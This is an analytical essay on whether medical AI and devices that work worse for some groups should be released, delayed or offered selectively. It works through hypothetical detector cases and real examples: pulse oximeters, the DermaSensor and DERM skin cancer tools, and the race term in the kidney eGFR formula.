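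Vandersluis and Savulescu think the researchers were right to release the tool for women only. Many women needed it urgently, and men were no worse off, since their doctors went on treating them as before. Extending the tool to men using the few records available might have harmed them and made the predictions for women less accurate. Making women wait would have been levelling down, because it would have left them worse off without helping men.

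The example is persuasive partly because the gap has an innocent explanation. The disease is rare in men, and men as a group haven't suffered historic injustice. Melanoma on dark skin is also rare, but the patients belong to a group that medicine has often treated badly.

### Melanoma on dark skin

Since nobody outside Google knows how well DermAssist works on dark skin, Vandersluis and Savulescu consider a hypothetical case in which the app helps light-skinned people with melanoma but harms dark-skinned ones, for instance by telling them that a cancer is harmless. They reject full release because it accepts harm to dark-skinned patients in order to help others. That leaves withholding the app from everyone or offering it only to light-skinned users.

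Offering the detector only to light-skinned users sounds like a hospital closing its emergency room to Black patients. They reply that the hospital could end the exclusion by changing its policy, whereas nobody can create an accurate detector for dark skin just by deciding to. They admit that the line is blurred, because the data may be missing for lack of effort, much as an emergency room may be open to everyone but far from where Black people live. They also point out that Google, then worth $1.5 trillion, could presumably have afforded representative data. But they assume that money alone couldn't have solved the problem quickly, and their argument depends heavily on that assumption.

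Past injustice matters in their argument because it may have caused part of the gap and because it makes better care more urgent. But keeping the app from light-skinned patients wouldn't repair any of that injustice. They want developers and health services to address it directly by telling dark-skinned patients why they can't use the app, making it cheaper and quicker for them to see a clinician, training clinicians to diagnose dark skin, and urgently collecting the missing data.

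A critic might say that light-skinned patients shouldn't benefit first when dark-skinned patients are already worse off. Vandersluis and Savulescu answer that the same principle would keep the breast cancer tool from women. Men of African descent get breast cancer more often than white men and have also suffered injustice, so a critic who cares about past injustice would have to deny the tool to well-off women for these men's sake. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no advantaged person may ever benefit first, but it doesn't answer a critic who objects that a rich company caused the gap by neglect. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that there may be fewer legitimate reasons for the missing data in the melanoma example.

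### When to release, delay or select

Under their procedure, the developer first asks whether using the system on patients from the group underrepresented in the data would do them more harm than good, compared with the care they would otherwise get. If not, the developer should release it to everyone, with accurate figures for each group. If so, the developer has to ask whether hospitals can reliably avoid using it on those patients. If they can, selective deployment is usually best. If they can't, the developer should withhold the system from everyone until it works reasonably well for the underrepresented group.

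Exclusion is easier to justify when the excluded patients keep care at least as good as before, when hospitals can offer them suitable services without AI, and when nobody could collect the missing data soon. It is harder to justify when the group has suffered past injustice, because the more disadvantage a group has suffered, the more effort the developer owes to include it, even when the extra data bring less benefit for the money.

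| | Found in B, full release | Found in B, selective deployment | Total, full release | Total, selective deployment | The procedure's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60 | 50 | 825 | 815 | Release to everyone |
| Case 2 | 50 | 50 | 815 | 815 | Unclear |
| Case 3 | 40 | 50 | 805 | 815 | Offer to A only |

In Case 1, group B would lose ten detections a year under selective deployment, so a gap in performance alone is no reason to exclude anyone. Sybil, an AI system that estimates lung cancer risk from scans, gives a person who will get cancer a higher score than one who won't about 88% of the time among women and 81% among men. A hospital would have no reason to keep it from men unless men did better without it. In Case 2, the procedure doesn't settle the question, but sorting patients has drawbacks and here would benefit nobody.

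Some recent proposals don't compare a system with existing care. *The future of multimorbidity management in the older adults* recommends approving a model only when differences between groups stay below a set limit, such as 5%. The detector would fail in all three cases, and so would the clinicians, whose detection rates differ by ten points. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* is more flexible. It bases the limit on how risky the system is and calls for either mitigation or delay when the gap exceeds it.

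Vandersluis and Savulescu appeal to Parfit's priority view, which explains why they wouldn't withhold the app from everyone. But if the hospital couldn't separate the groups in Case 3, they would apparently choose withholding, which a prioritarian would do only by giving extreme weight to B's detections. They rule out full release on a different principle, that doctors shouldn't harm some patients to help others.

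### How would a hospital know which case it is in?

The procedure needs a reliable estimate of how the system affects each group. Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, argue that developers rarely have one. A system usually does best on its developer's own tests, so a good result there doesn't show that it will help patients, even in the group it supposedly serves well. The benefit that justifies leaving group B out may therefore be much smaller than it looks. Vandersluis and Savulescu grant that DermAssist's benefit to light-skinned patients is "postulated, but not proven".

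A hospital can sort its patients carefully by group and still be surprised by a change in how its AI performs. In a British breast screening study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI recalled twice as many women after a change in the type of X-ray machine.

Gallifant and colleagues recommend a period of silent evaluation, in which the system runs without doctors seeing its results. In the running example, a month of this would cover about 75 of A's cancers but only eight of B's, and A would lose about 19 detections. To learn whether it faced Case 1 or Case 3, the hospital would need about a year of its own results, or about a month of pooled results from a dozen similar hospitals. It could therefore switch the detector on for A after a short trial and keep it silent for B, which would be selective deployment with a definite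 purpose and an end date. Over the year, B would lose ten detections if the detector was the one in Case 1, and avoid losing ten if it was the one in Case 3.

During silent evaluation, the detector would flag some cancers in B that clinicians had missed. Someone independent should check those flags every week or so. Otherwise the hospital would fail to act on correct warnings and never learn that they were correct.

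Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* that finding no statistically significant harm in a small sample of a group isn't evidence that a system is safe for that group. They propose that a hospital review the system at set stages and decide each time whether to continue using it, gather more evidence, restrict its use, or pause or retire it. If a group has too few local patients to judge safety, the hospital can restrict the system or add human review while it collects data.

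In a later paper, *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) keep selective deployment as an option in some circumstances, as part of a broader procedure for sorting AI systems by risk. They score each harm and each benefit by multiplying its probability, its size and the uncertainty of the estimates. This works badly for underrepresented groups. If the shortage of data on B makes harms and benefits equally uncertain, both scores rise by the same proportion and the ratio between them doesn't change. A hospital that wanted to be careful with B would have to let uncertainty raise the harm scores but not the benefit scores.

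Selective deployment could also have effects that no accuracy test would detect. Gallifant and colleagues warn that its second-order effects are more complicated than a count of patients helped. Clinicians might lose practice, for example. If the AI took over group A, the clinicians who look after group B would see a tenth as many cancers as before. If their detection rate in B then fell from 50% to 40%, B would be no better off than under full release in Case 3.

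### Who belongs to group B?

Goetz and colleagues distinguish exclusion on biological grounds, such as sex, from exclusion on social grounds, which can repeat the neglect that made the data scarce. Race is mostly a social category. Dark skin can make a photograph harder to read, but skin tone varies widely among patients recorded as Black, as it does among those recorded as white or Asian. A hospital that used race to decide which patients get a skin cancer detector would therefore exclude some whom the detector serves well and include some whom it serves badly. Sorting by skin tone would be more accurate, though the law may treat it the same as sorting by race.

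A social category can still carry medical information, for social reasons. Zink and colleagues studied bowel cancer in 77,836 American adults, about two-thirds of them Black. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, Black participants were less likely to report a family history of the disease and more likely not to know whether they had one, yet they got the cancer more often. Their family histories were probably less complete, and a risk calculator that included race could correct for this. Knowing someone's race can therefore sometimes help a system serve them better, which gives developers an alternative to excluding them.

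Groups also overlap. Kaur and colleagues tested a model that predicts heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* reports that it worked acceptably overall but worse for younger Black patients, and that neither rebalancing the data nor training separate models by race fully solved the problem. A hospital that checked results only by race, or only by age, might have missed the problem. A system may also fail a group that nobody has thought to define. Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest that the breast cancer tool might also serve trans women and very young women poorly. Excluding each such group could leave a hospital with a set of exclusions too complicated for any clinic to keep track of.

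Sometimes the people a system may serve badly are the ones who most need it. The English health service has considered AI software that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. The *Equality Impact Assessment* from NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments and devices to use, notes that the studies left out some high-risk patients, including people with inherited conditions that cause bowel cancer. The software may not work reliably for them. Excluding them would be cautious, but would keep the software from the patients in whom doctors are most likely to find growths.

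Mistakes in sorting can cancel out the benefit. Suppose that in Case 3 staff wrongly send 20 of B's 100 cancer patients to the detector and 45 of A's 900 to a clinician. Compared with full release, B gains eight detections and A loses about 11. Selective deployment is then worthwhile only if one detection in B counts for more than 1.4 in A. Many people would accept that weighting, but the policy no longer helps B without making A worse off.

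### Will the exclusion end?

Vandersluis and Savulescu call selective deployment a short-term solution, but critics worry that it will become permanent. A developer may stop at the version that works for the majority, and exclusion can also cut off the data needed to improve it, because the system collects no photographs from people who aren't allowed to use it. Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to confirm that there is a good scientific reason for excluding a group and that the developer carries out its plan to include them. Goetz and colleagues add that updating a system is fairly easy once a hospital has it running, so the developer could include an excluded group quickly when the data arrive.

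For very small groups the exclusion may be permanent. At 3,000 cases a year, American hospitals would need more than 300 years to collect records from as many men with breast cancer as the Cambridge tool used from women. A useful model for men might need far fewer records, but someone with a unique combination of conditions will never have enough people like them in the data. Vandersluis and Savulescu think the main danger for such patients is that a hospital uses the system on them by accident. That seems right for patients whose doctors are good. But existing care is also a danger to a group whose clinicians find only half of its cancers, and the hospital owes that group something better.

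### Giving everyone the system, with a safety net

Mitigated deployment excludes no one, and Abdulrahman and Trengove want hospitals to use results from everyday care to improve the system for the groups it serves worse. In Case 3, the AI and a clinician who also examined B's patients would together find 70 of B's 100 cancers if they made their mistakes independently.

This assumes that the clinician's judgement stays independent, and it may not. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) reports that studies have found clinicians tend to rely too much on an algorithm's advice and make mistakes when it is wrong, novices more so than experts. Suppose the AI misses 60 of B's cancers and the clinician, working independently, would catch 30 of them. If she accepts the AI's all-clear half the time, she catches 15, and the total drops from 70 to 55. If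 she accepts it two-thirds of the time, the total is 50, the same as clinicians achieve alone. If she accepts it more often than that, B would do better without the AI. So the clinician should record her own opinion before she sees the AI's result, and the hospital should measure how often she changes her mind.

A safety net can also be a different cut-off for the group a system serves badly. The stool test for bowel cancer works less well for women, so Sweden sends women for a colonoscopy when the test shows 40 micrograms of blood per gram of stool, and men at 80. This has made the shares of cancers found in women and men more equal without excluding women from the test or missing more cancers in men, though more women now have a colonoscopy that finds nothing.

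### Sending the difficult cases to a clinician

Sorting photographs instead of people requires software that can pick out the cases the detector is likely to get wrong, and Goetz and colleagues describe several methods. Out-of-distribution detection compares a new photograph with those the system learned from and rejects it if it looks too different. Developers can also train several versions of a system and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Conformal prediction gives a range of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee that the range contains the right answer in a set share of cases, such as 95%. When the range is wide, the hospital can ask a clinician.

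Such methods can fail on the same patients as the detector, because they often learn from the same data. The guarantee can also mislead, since a rate of 95% across all 1,000 patients could mean 97% in group A and only 77% in group B, and nobody would notice without checking B separately. Goetz and colleagues therefore advise against relying on these methods alone where the risk is medium or high, and want a person involved whenever the result directly affects a patient.

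A related idea is to hide doubtful predictions from the clinician. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, found that using a second model to do this can improve the combined results of clinicians and AI. This partly addresses over-reliance, because clinicians can't defer to advice they never see. But it still depends on the second model recognising a poor prediction for a patient unlike those in its data.

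DermAssist apparently refers questionable images to a human specialist before it gives the user a result. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this could work well and bring in more varied data. But if dark-skinned users' photographs nearly always go to a person, those users aren't really getting the AI, and the company should say so. Vandersluis and Savulescu compare such a system to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside.

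### Telling patients how well it works for people like them

A hospital could also offer the detector to everyone, tell each patient how accurate it is for people like them, and let them choose. In Case 3, it would tell a patient in B that the detector finds 40 of every 100 cancers in her group and clinicians find 50. Most patients in B would presumably choose the clinician, so the outcome would be close to that of selective deployment, but the patients would have made the choice themselves. A patient who couldn't get an appointment for six months might sensibly choose the detector, and a rule that excluded her group would take that option away. She would also need to know that the detector misses 60 of every 100 cancers in her group, so an all-clear means little.

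Vandersluis and Savulescu say this works only if the system is accurate enough to be useful for the group and the developer can produce trustworthy figures from sparse data. Google's validation data for its skin algorithm included only one photograph of the darkest skin type, so nobody could calculate the algorithm's accuracy for that group. In such a case, a developer can honestly say only that the accuracy is unknown.

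### Algorithms that work better for the disadvantaged

A system can also work better for a traditionally disadvantaged group. Grote and Keeling call such systems affirmative algorithms and defend them. Their example is knee pain. Doctors grade arthritis from X-rays on a scale that researchers developed decades ago with white British patients, and Black patients in the United States often have more pain than their grade suggests. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained an algorithm on X-rays from a more diverse group, 20% of them Black, to predict the pain that patients reported. It accounted for much more of the difference in pain between Black and white patients than the standard scale did. Grote and Keeling suppose, for the sake of argument, that the algorithm is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones.

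They argue that patients can complain about the final diagnosis but not about the algorithm's output on its own. Suppose a clinician is right about 90% of white patients and 70% of Black patients, and an algorithm is right about 70% of white patients and 90% of Black patients. By their reckoning, averaging the two judgements would give 80% accuracy for both groups. Using the algorithm for Black patients and the clinician for white patients would give 90% for both, but they reject this because handing Black patients over to a machine could be degrading. This reverses the selective deployment in the melanoma example, where the group left with human doctors seems to be the one missing out. Part of the objection in both cases must therefore be to sorting patients by group at all.

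Grote and Keeling prefer that the clinician and the algorithm each judge every X-ray and state how confident they are, with the clinician deferring when she is unsure and the algorithm isn't. In theory, this also gives 90% for both groups. But it requires the clinician to be less confident about the patients she misjudges. A doctor who wrongly believes that Black people feel less pain may be too sure of herself to defer. They also suggest that the algorithm could highlight the parts of the X-ray that influenced it, so that clinicians learn to read Black patients' knees better.

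Suppose the hospital in the running example could buy a detector that found 60% of cancers in A, as clinicians do, and 85% in B. The gap between the groups would be as wide as in Case 1, so a rule that limited gaps to 5% would block the detector. But it would find 35 more cancers a year in B than clinicians do, and no fewer in A. Someone who gives priority to the worse off has more reason to welcome this detector than a utilitarian does, while a telic egalitarian would have to regret that its gap is wider than the clinicians'.

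An algorithm that favours a disadvantaged group can still harm it. Doctors use the severity of arthritis to decide who should have knee surgery, so a higher score could get more Black patients an operation they need. But Pierson and colleagues didn't establish why those patients were in more pain. Grote and Keeling warn that if the cause lies outside the knee, in stress or physically demanding work, the pain may return after surgery, and the patients will have had the operation for nothing.

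## What do pulse oximeters, skin cancer AI and the kidney formula show?

The detector in the running example is invented, but regulators and doctors have faced much the same choice with real tools. Pulse oximeters, AI for skin cancer, and the formula American laboratories use to estimate kidney function have all raised concerns that they work worse for some groups than for others. Only the skin cancer tools use AI, but doctors have relied on oximeters and kidney formulas for decades, so we can see what people did once they knew about the problem.

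### Oxygen readings that are too high

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs this light differently from blood that isn't, so the device can estimate how much oxygen the blood holds. Skin pigment also affects the light. To check the estimate, doctors have to take blood from an artery. If that sample shows an oxygen level below 88% but the oximeter shows a reassuring figure, such as 92% to 96%, the patient has occult (hidden) hypoxemia.

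A 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which made the problem widely known, found occult hypoxemia in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients with reassuring readings, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors. Later studies mostly found smaller gaps in the same direction. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, a review, describes a study by Henry and colleagues that also covered Asian and American Indian patients, whose rates (6.6% each) were as high as those of Black patients. The table adds results for children, from *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, and for infants, from *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. The studies defined and counted cases differently, so figures are comparable only within a row.

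| Occult hypoxemia in | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2020 study | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Hospital patients, Henry and colleagues | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Hospitalised children | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Infants | 9.2% | 7.7% |

A small difference in average error can produce a large difference in missed cases. In the study of children, the oximeter read 3.5 points too high on average for white children and 4.3 points too high for Black children. Occult hypoxemia was about two-thirds more common in the Black children's readings.

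Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings wouldn't solve the problem, because their readings are also less consistent. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* studied American veterans on general wards. If a white patient's oximeter reading had recently matched an artery sample, doctors could be fairly confident that a later normal reading wasn't hiding dangerously low oxygen. They could be less confident if the patient was Black.

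The amount of harm this has done is less clear. In Henry and colleagues' data, surgical patients with occult hypoxemia had about three times the odds of dying in hospital, though the true figure could plausibly be between 1.2 and 7.3 times. Some of those patients may have died because they were already sicker, not because their low oxygen went unnoticed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about whether the harm differs by race. It did find signs that Black patients with undetected low oxygen receive worse treatment than white patients in the same position.

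### Why has nobody withdrawn the oximeter?

The oximeter is almost certainly a Case 1 device, one that serves Black patients worse than white patients but better than the alternatives would. Without it, a nurse would have to look for a blue tinge in the lips, which is harder to see on dark skin, or take blood from an artery, which hurts and shows the oxygen level at only one moment. Withdrawing oximeters would therefore be levelling down and might well harm Black patients most.

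For a particular decision, a pulse oximeter can leave a patient worse off than having none. *The Silent Saboteur* describes a Black patient whom a hospital might send home with a reading of 92%, even though the patient's real oxygen level is dangerously low. The oximeter has harmed that patient if the doctor would otherwise have taken an artery sample. Hospitals can keep using the device and take a sample whenever a borderline reading would decide what happens next. They could also aim for a higher reading in Black patients. The review of skin pigmentation cites a study in which a target of 92% was reliable for white patients and 95% for Black patients. But a higher target would give some Black patients more oxygen than they need, and race is a poor guide to skin tone.

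The British government's independent review of equity in medical devices, led by the public health professor Margaret Whitehead, found in March 2024 that oximeters can overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. American studies had linked this to worse outcomes, though the review found no NHS studies that did. Whitehead's panel wanted the NHS to warn staff and patients, and to watch how a patient's readings change over time instead of trusting a single number. It also wanted stricter standards for new devices, but it didn't recommend taking oximeters out of use.

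How long the gap has lasted is much harder to defend. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Lipnick and colleagues noted that researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago. In 2013 the FDA recommended that people with dark skin make up at least 15% of participants in manufacturers' tests. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter, which found that only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour.

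The 2013 accuracy limit was also flawed because it applied to all participants together. It allowed a typical error (root mean square) of about three percentage points, so a device could meet it with an error of two points for 85% of participants and six points for the other 15%.

The FDA warned patients and doctors about the problem in 2021 and held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. It published draft guidance on 7 January 2025, according to its *Pulse Oximeters* page. Under the draft, manufacturers would test each device on at least 150 people across three groups, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA would publish a list of oximeters that work comparably across skin tones. It expects that some existing models already do, and intends to review new labels for those within 30 days. The draft doesn't cover oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of those in pharmacies.

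The FDA hasn't finished its oximeter guidance, and even the final version would only be a recommendation. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA put the guidance on its second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year, which covers documents it will publish if it has the resources.

Manufacturers have moved faster than the regulator. The FDA has cleared a Philips sensor with a reported error of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). It has also cleared a Medtronic processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones (3BL Media, *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*). If these devices work as described, it was possible to equalise accuracy across skin tones, and Black patients can fairly complain that nobody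 insisted on it sooner.

The FDA could have refused to clear new oximeters that performed worse on dark skin while leaving existing ones in use. Refusing the only skin cancer detector deprives patients of its benefits, but refusing the fiftieth oximeter does them very little harm, because hospitals can still buy the other 49. So the leverage argument for withholding is much stronger for a new version of a common device than for the first of its kind.

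### How well does skin cancer AI work on dark skin?

There is still little good evidence. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) found 18 suitable studies, only six of which reported complete counts of correct and incorrect results. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (Okwei, 2026) cites a finding that only 30% of dermatology AI programs included data on their use in skin of colour.

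AI has often done worse on darker skin in studies that compare skin tones. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that ChatGPT-4o, tested on 324 images with biopsy results, was significantly less accurate for melanoma on darker skin. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested four consumer apps, including ChatGPT. The apps named the right condition for 25% of images of the lightest skin, 22% of medium skin and 18% of the darkest skin.

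The apps' bigger fault was that they worked badly for everyone, so the case against them rests on safety. When they only had to tell cancers from harmless lesions, they caught 47% of the cancers on average. They caught 43% on the lightest skin, which was below the average, and the differences between skin types could have been due to chance.

There is also little evidence on the baseline. In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) searched 3,724 articles and found 16 studies comparing how accurately doctors and medical students diagnose conditions on light and dark skin.

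### What did the FDA decide about DermaSensor?

In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who aren't dermatologists. It shines light on a mole or other lesion that a doctor already finds suspicious, and its machine learning software then recommends monitoring the lesion or investigating further. *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision, describes the main trial, in which doctors in the United States and Australia used the device on 1,579 lesions in 1,005 patients and biopsied every lesion. About 97% of the patients were white, and seven were Black.

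| | DermaSensor alone | Doctors alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (of 224) | 95.5% | 83.0% |
| Harmless lesions correctly cleared (of 1,355) | 20.7% | 54.2% |
| Melanomas found in the three darker skin types (of 12) | 10 | 8 |

The counts of cancers and melanomas include severely abnormal moles. The device found more cancers than the doctors, but it also flagged about four in five harmless lesions, far more than the doctors did.

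For darker skin, the FDA compared DermaSensor with doctors working alone. The device found ten of the 12 cancers and the doctors found eight, which the FDA took to suggest a margin of safety. The device probably worked better in the lightest skin type, where it found all ten melanomas. But these numbers are too small to show much. The device's true detection rate in darker skin could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%, and the doctors' from 39% to 86%.

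In a further test, doctors looked at photographs of lesions, decided whether to refer the patient, and then saw the device's result and could change their minds. Overall, the result helped them find more melanomas, but in skin type IV, the lightest of the three darker types, their detection rate fell from 73% to 58%. That figure comes from only two lesions.

The FDA released the device to everyone, with a warning in its labelling that there is less data on melanoma in the three darker skin types and that doctors should decide whether to refer these patients mainly on their own clinical concern. Presumably, this means a worried doctor should refer the patient even if the device recommends monitoring. The warning is a form of mitigated deployment, but it works only if doctors remember it. The FDA also required the company to test the device further after release in groups representative of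 the US population, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*.

The FDA has since applied a similar approach to melanoma devices for doctors trained in skin cancer. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026) gave these devices an easier route to market from April 2026, but requires manufacturers to test them on patients representative of those they are meant for, including by skin type. The labelling must name any groups for whom the device may not work as expected or hasn't been validated. Manufacturers must also collect data after release unless the FDA decides this is unnecessary. Most of the FDA's expert panel had thought there wasn't yet enough information to write adequate rules of this kind. The FDA disagreed, partly because these devices only assist a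 doctor, and it expects patients to benefit from having more of them.

These rules rely heavily on disclosure. Doctors treating patients benefit from knowing that a manufacturer hasn't validated a device on dark skin, but disclosure doesn't oblige anyone to collect the missing data.

### What did NICE decide about DERM?

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, has a bigger role in diagnosis than DermaSensor. A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient urgently, a member of staff photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens, and the software classifies it. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a doctor looking at the photograph. DERM is attractive because it could shorten waits. England's health service had more than 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023/24, and 120,000 of those patients waited longer than the 28-day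 standard, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

NICE's expert committee initially recommended more research, but NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), let the NHS use DERM for three years under certain conditions. The company must collect evidence on how well DERM works, particularly in people with black or brown skin, and a healthcare professional must review those patients' cases. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't meet its conditions. NHS England recommends that professionals keep reviewing the cases of patients with black or brown skin for all three years, while hospitals can stop reviewing other patients' cases once they are confident in the system.

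In NHS data, DERM found 97% of cancers, but nearly all the evidence comes from white patients. One of the main studies included no Black patients, and in another 1% of patients were Black. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, reports that DERM hasn't missed a cancer in the two darkest skin types since 2020. NICE thought this was encouraging but based on a small amount of data. The company's *DERM Instructions for Use* (2026) recommends caution when using DERM on those skin types.

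Skin Analytics argued against delay by pointing to problems with existing care. It told NICE that a third of the most dangerous skin cancers end up on routine waiting lists, where patients can wait up to a year. The company said Black and Asian patients are on those lists more often because clinicians are less accurate at assessing their skin, and it added in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* that the resulting delays fall disproportionately on them. If DERM frees dermatologists to see routine patients sooner, dark-skinned patients could gain even if DERM never examines them. That part of the argument is plausible, but NICE wasn't sure how much of dermatologists' time DERM would free.

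The human review probably finds few cancers. In an evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, which covered patients of all skin types, reviewers overturned 754 (36%) of DERM's decisions to discharge patients. Seven of those patients had cancer, mostly low-risk types, or about one cancer for every 300 reviews.

How much the review helps dark-skinned patients depends on how many of their cancers DERM misses, which nobody knows. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. Skin Analytics reports that people from Black, Asian and mixed backgrounds make up 4.5% of these patients, and fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people. On these rough figures, about seven in every 1,000 referred patients from these backgrounds have cancer. If DERM misses 5% of those cancers, as it may in white patients, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 patients to catch one missed cancer.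 At the £8.20 that NICE quotes for a review, that would cost about £25,000. If DERM misses 40%, they would catch one for every 375 patients, at about £3,100 each. The review guards against a risk of unknown size, and it costs the NHS fairly little overall because so few patients need it. But it could slow down care for the people it protects if they have to wait for a reviewer while DERM discharges other patients the same day.

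The main study, described on the University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM* page, will use the records of at least 200,000 patients, half of them from services that use DERM. It was still being set up in mid-2026, more than a year into the three-year period. Even a study of that size may not settle the matter, because its 100,000 DERM patients should include about 6,000 with cancer, but only about 30 of those would be Black or Asian. Even if DERM found all 30, its true miss rate in these groups could still be as high as one in ten.

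Meanwhile, use of the system is spreading. In *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (October 2026), the company described the rollout as the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. NICE should probably decide now what it will do in 2028 if the figures for dark skin are still too uncertain. The sensible choice then would be to keep the human review, since the alternatives are to drop a safeguard without evidence or to take DERM away from everyone.

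### What did the race term in the kidney formula do?

Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, which healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Doctors therefore estimate how well someone's kidneys are filtering from the level of creatinine in their blood, adjusted for age and sex. For a man with a creatinine level $c$ above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the standard American formula of 2009 was

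$$\text{eGFR} = 141\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\text{age}}\times 1.159 \text{ (if Black)}$$

The result, the estimated glomerular filtration rate, is about 100 in a healthy young adult. The last term raised it by 16% for Black patients, because Black participants in the research had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same kidney function. Researchers have attributed this to differences in muscle mass, but *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* notes that others later questioned the evidence.

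Kidney patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. Because the formula gave Black patients higher estimates, they reached 20 later than other patients with the same blood test results.

In 2021 a task force of the country's two main kidney organisations recommended a new formula, which researchers had fitted again without race:

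$$\text{eGFR} = 142\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200}\times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that some experts saw the change as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice, while others thought it was unscientific to sort patients into Black and non-Black.

The task force relied mainly on a 2021 study by Lesley Inker and colleagues, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Inker and colleagues tested both formulas on 4,050 people, 14% of them Black, whose kidney function had been measured directly. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the formulas, for a man aged 60.

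| | 2009 formula | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, Black patients | 3.7 too high | 3.6 too low |
| Typical error, other patients | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |
| Estimates within 30% of the true value, Black patients | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| Estimates within 30% of the true value, other patients | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Creatinine at which a Black man's waiting time can start | 3.61 | 3.38 |
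| Creatinine at which another man's waiting time can start | 3.19 | 3.38 |

Whether the gap shrank depends on how we measure it. The share of reasonably accurate estimates is now almost the same in both groups, mainly because it fell for patients who aren't Black. But the gap between the groups' typical errors grew from about three points to more than seven, since the formula now underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in everyone else. Accuracy for the whole population fell slightly. The change did make the formula treat patients the same regardless of race, so two men of the same age with the same blood test result now get the same estimate.

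### Who gained from dropping the race term?

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with kidney disease and calculated their estimates with and without the race term. Without it, their estimates fell to 20 a median of 1.9 years earlier. That calculation deleted the term from the old formula, but the 2021 formula moves the threshold for Black patients only a little more than half as far, so the typical gain may be closer to one year.

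The national transplant network required the new method for new patients from July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this did not help Black patients already on the waiting list. In January 2023 the network therefore told transplant centres to correct those patients' waiting times. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 Black patients had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time, and that more than 2,800 of them had since had a transplant.

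Donated kidneys are scarce and the change created no more of them, so a patient who moves up the list moves ahead of someone else. Patients who aren't Black also now start to build up waiting time slightly later than before, which leaves them worse off in this respect. But their earlier advantage came partly from a formula that delayed other people with the same blood test result, so they had a weak claim to keep it. The change is a transfer to a group that had been losing out, not levelling down. The maker of the American care-management algorithm made a similar transfer when it moved places to sicker Black patients.

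The effect on diagnoses is more mixed. Inker and colleagues estimated that the new formula would find more kidney disease among Black Americans and about the same amount or less among others. Earlier diagnosis lets doctors start protective drugs sooner, but because the formula tends to underestimate Black people's kidney function, it will also diagnose some who are healthy.

The change could harm some Black patients by affecting which drugs and doses they get. Doctors reduce the doses of many drugs when the kidneys work poorly, and they shouldn't prescribe metformin, a common diabetes drug, when the estimate is below 30. A Black patient whose true figure is 32 but whose estimate is now 28 would be denied a drug that is safe for them. In other patients, an overestimate could lead to doses that are too high. The change affects fewer prescriptions than it otherwise would, because many American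 drug labels base the dose on an older formula that never included race.

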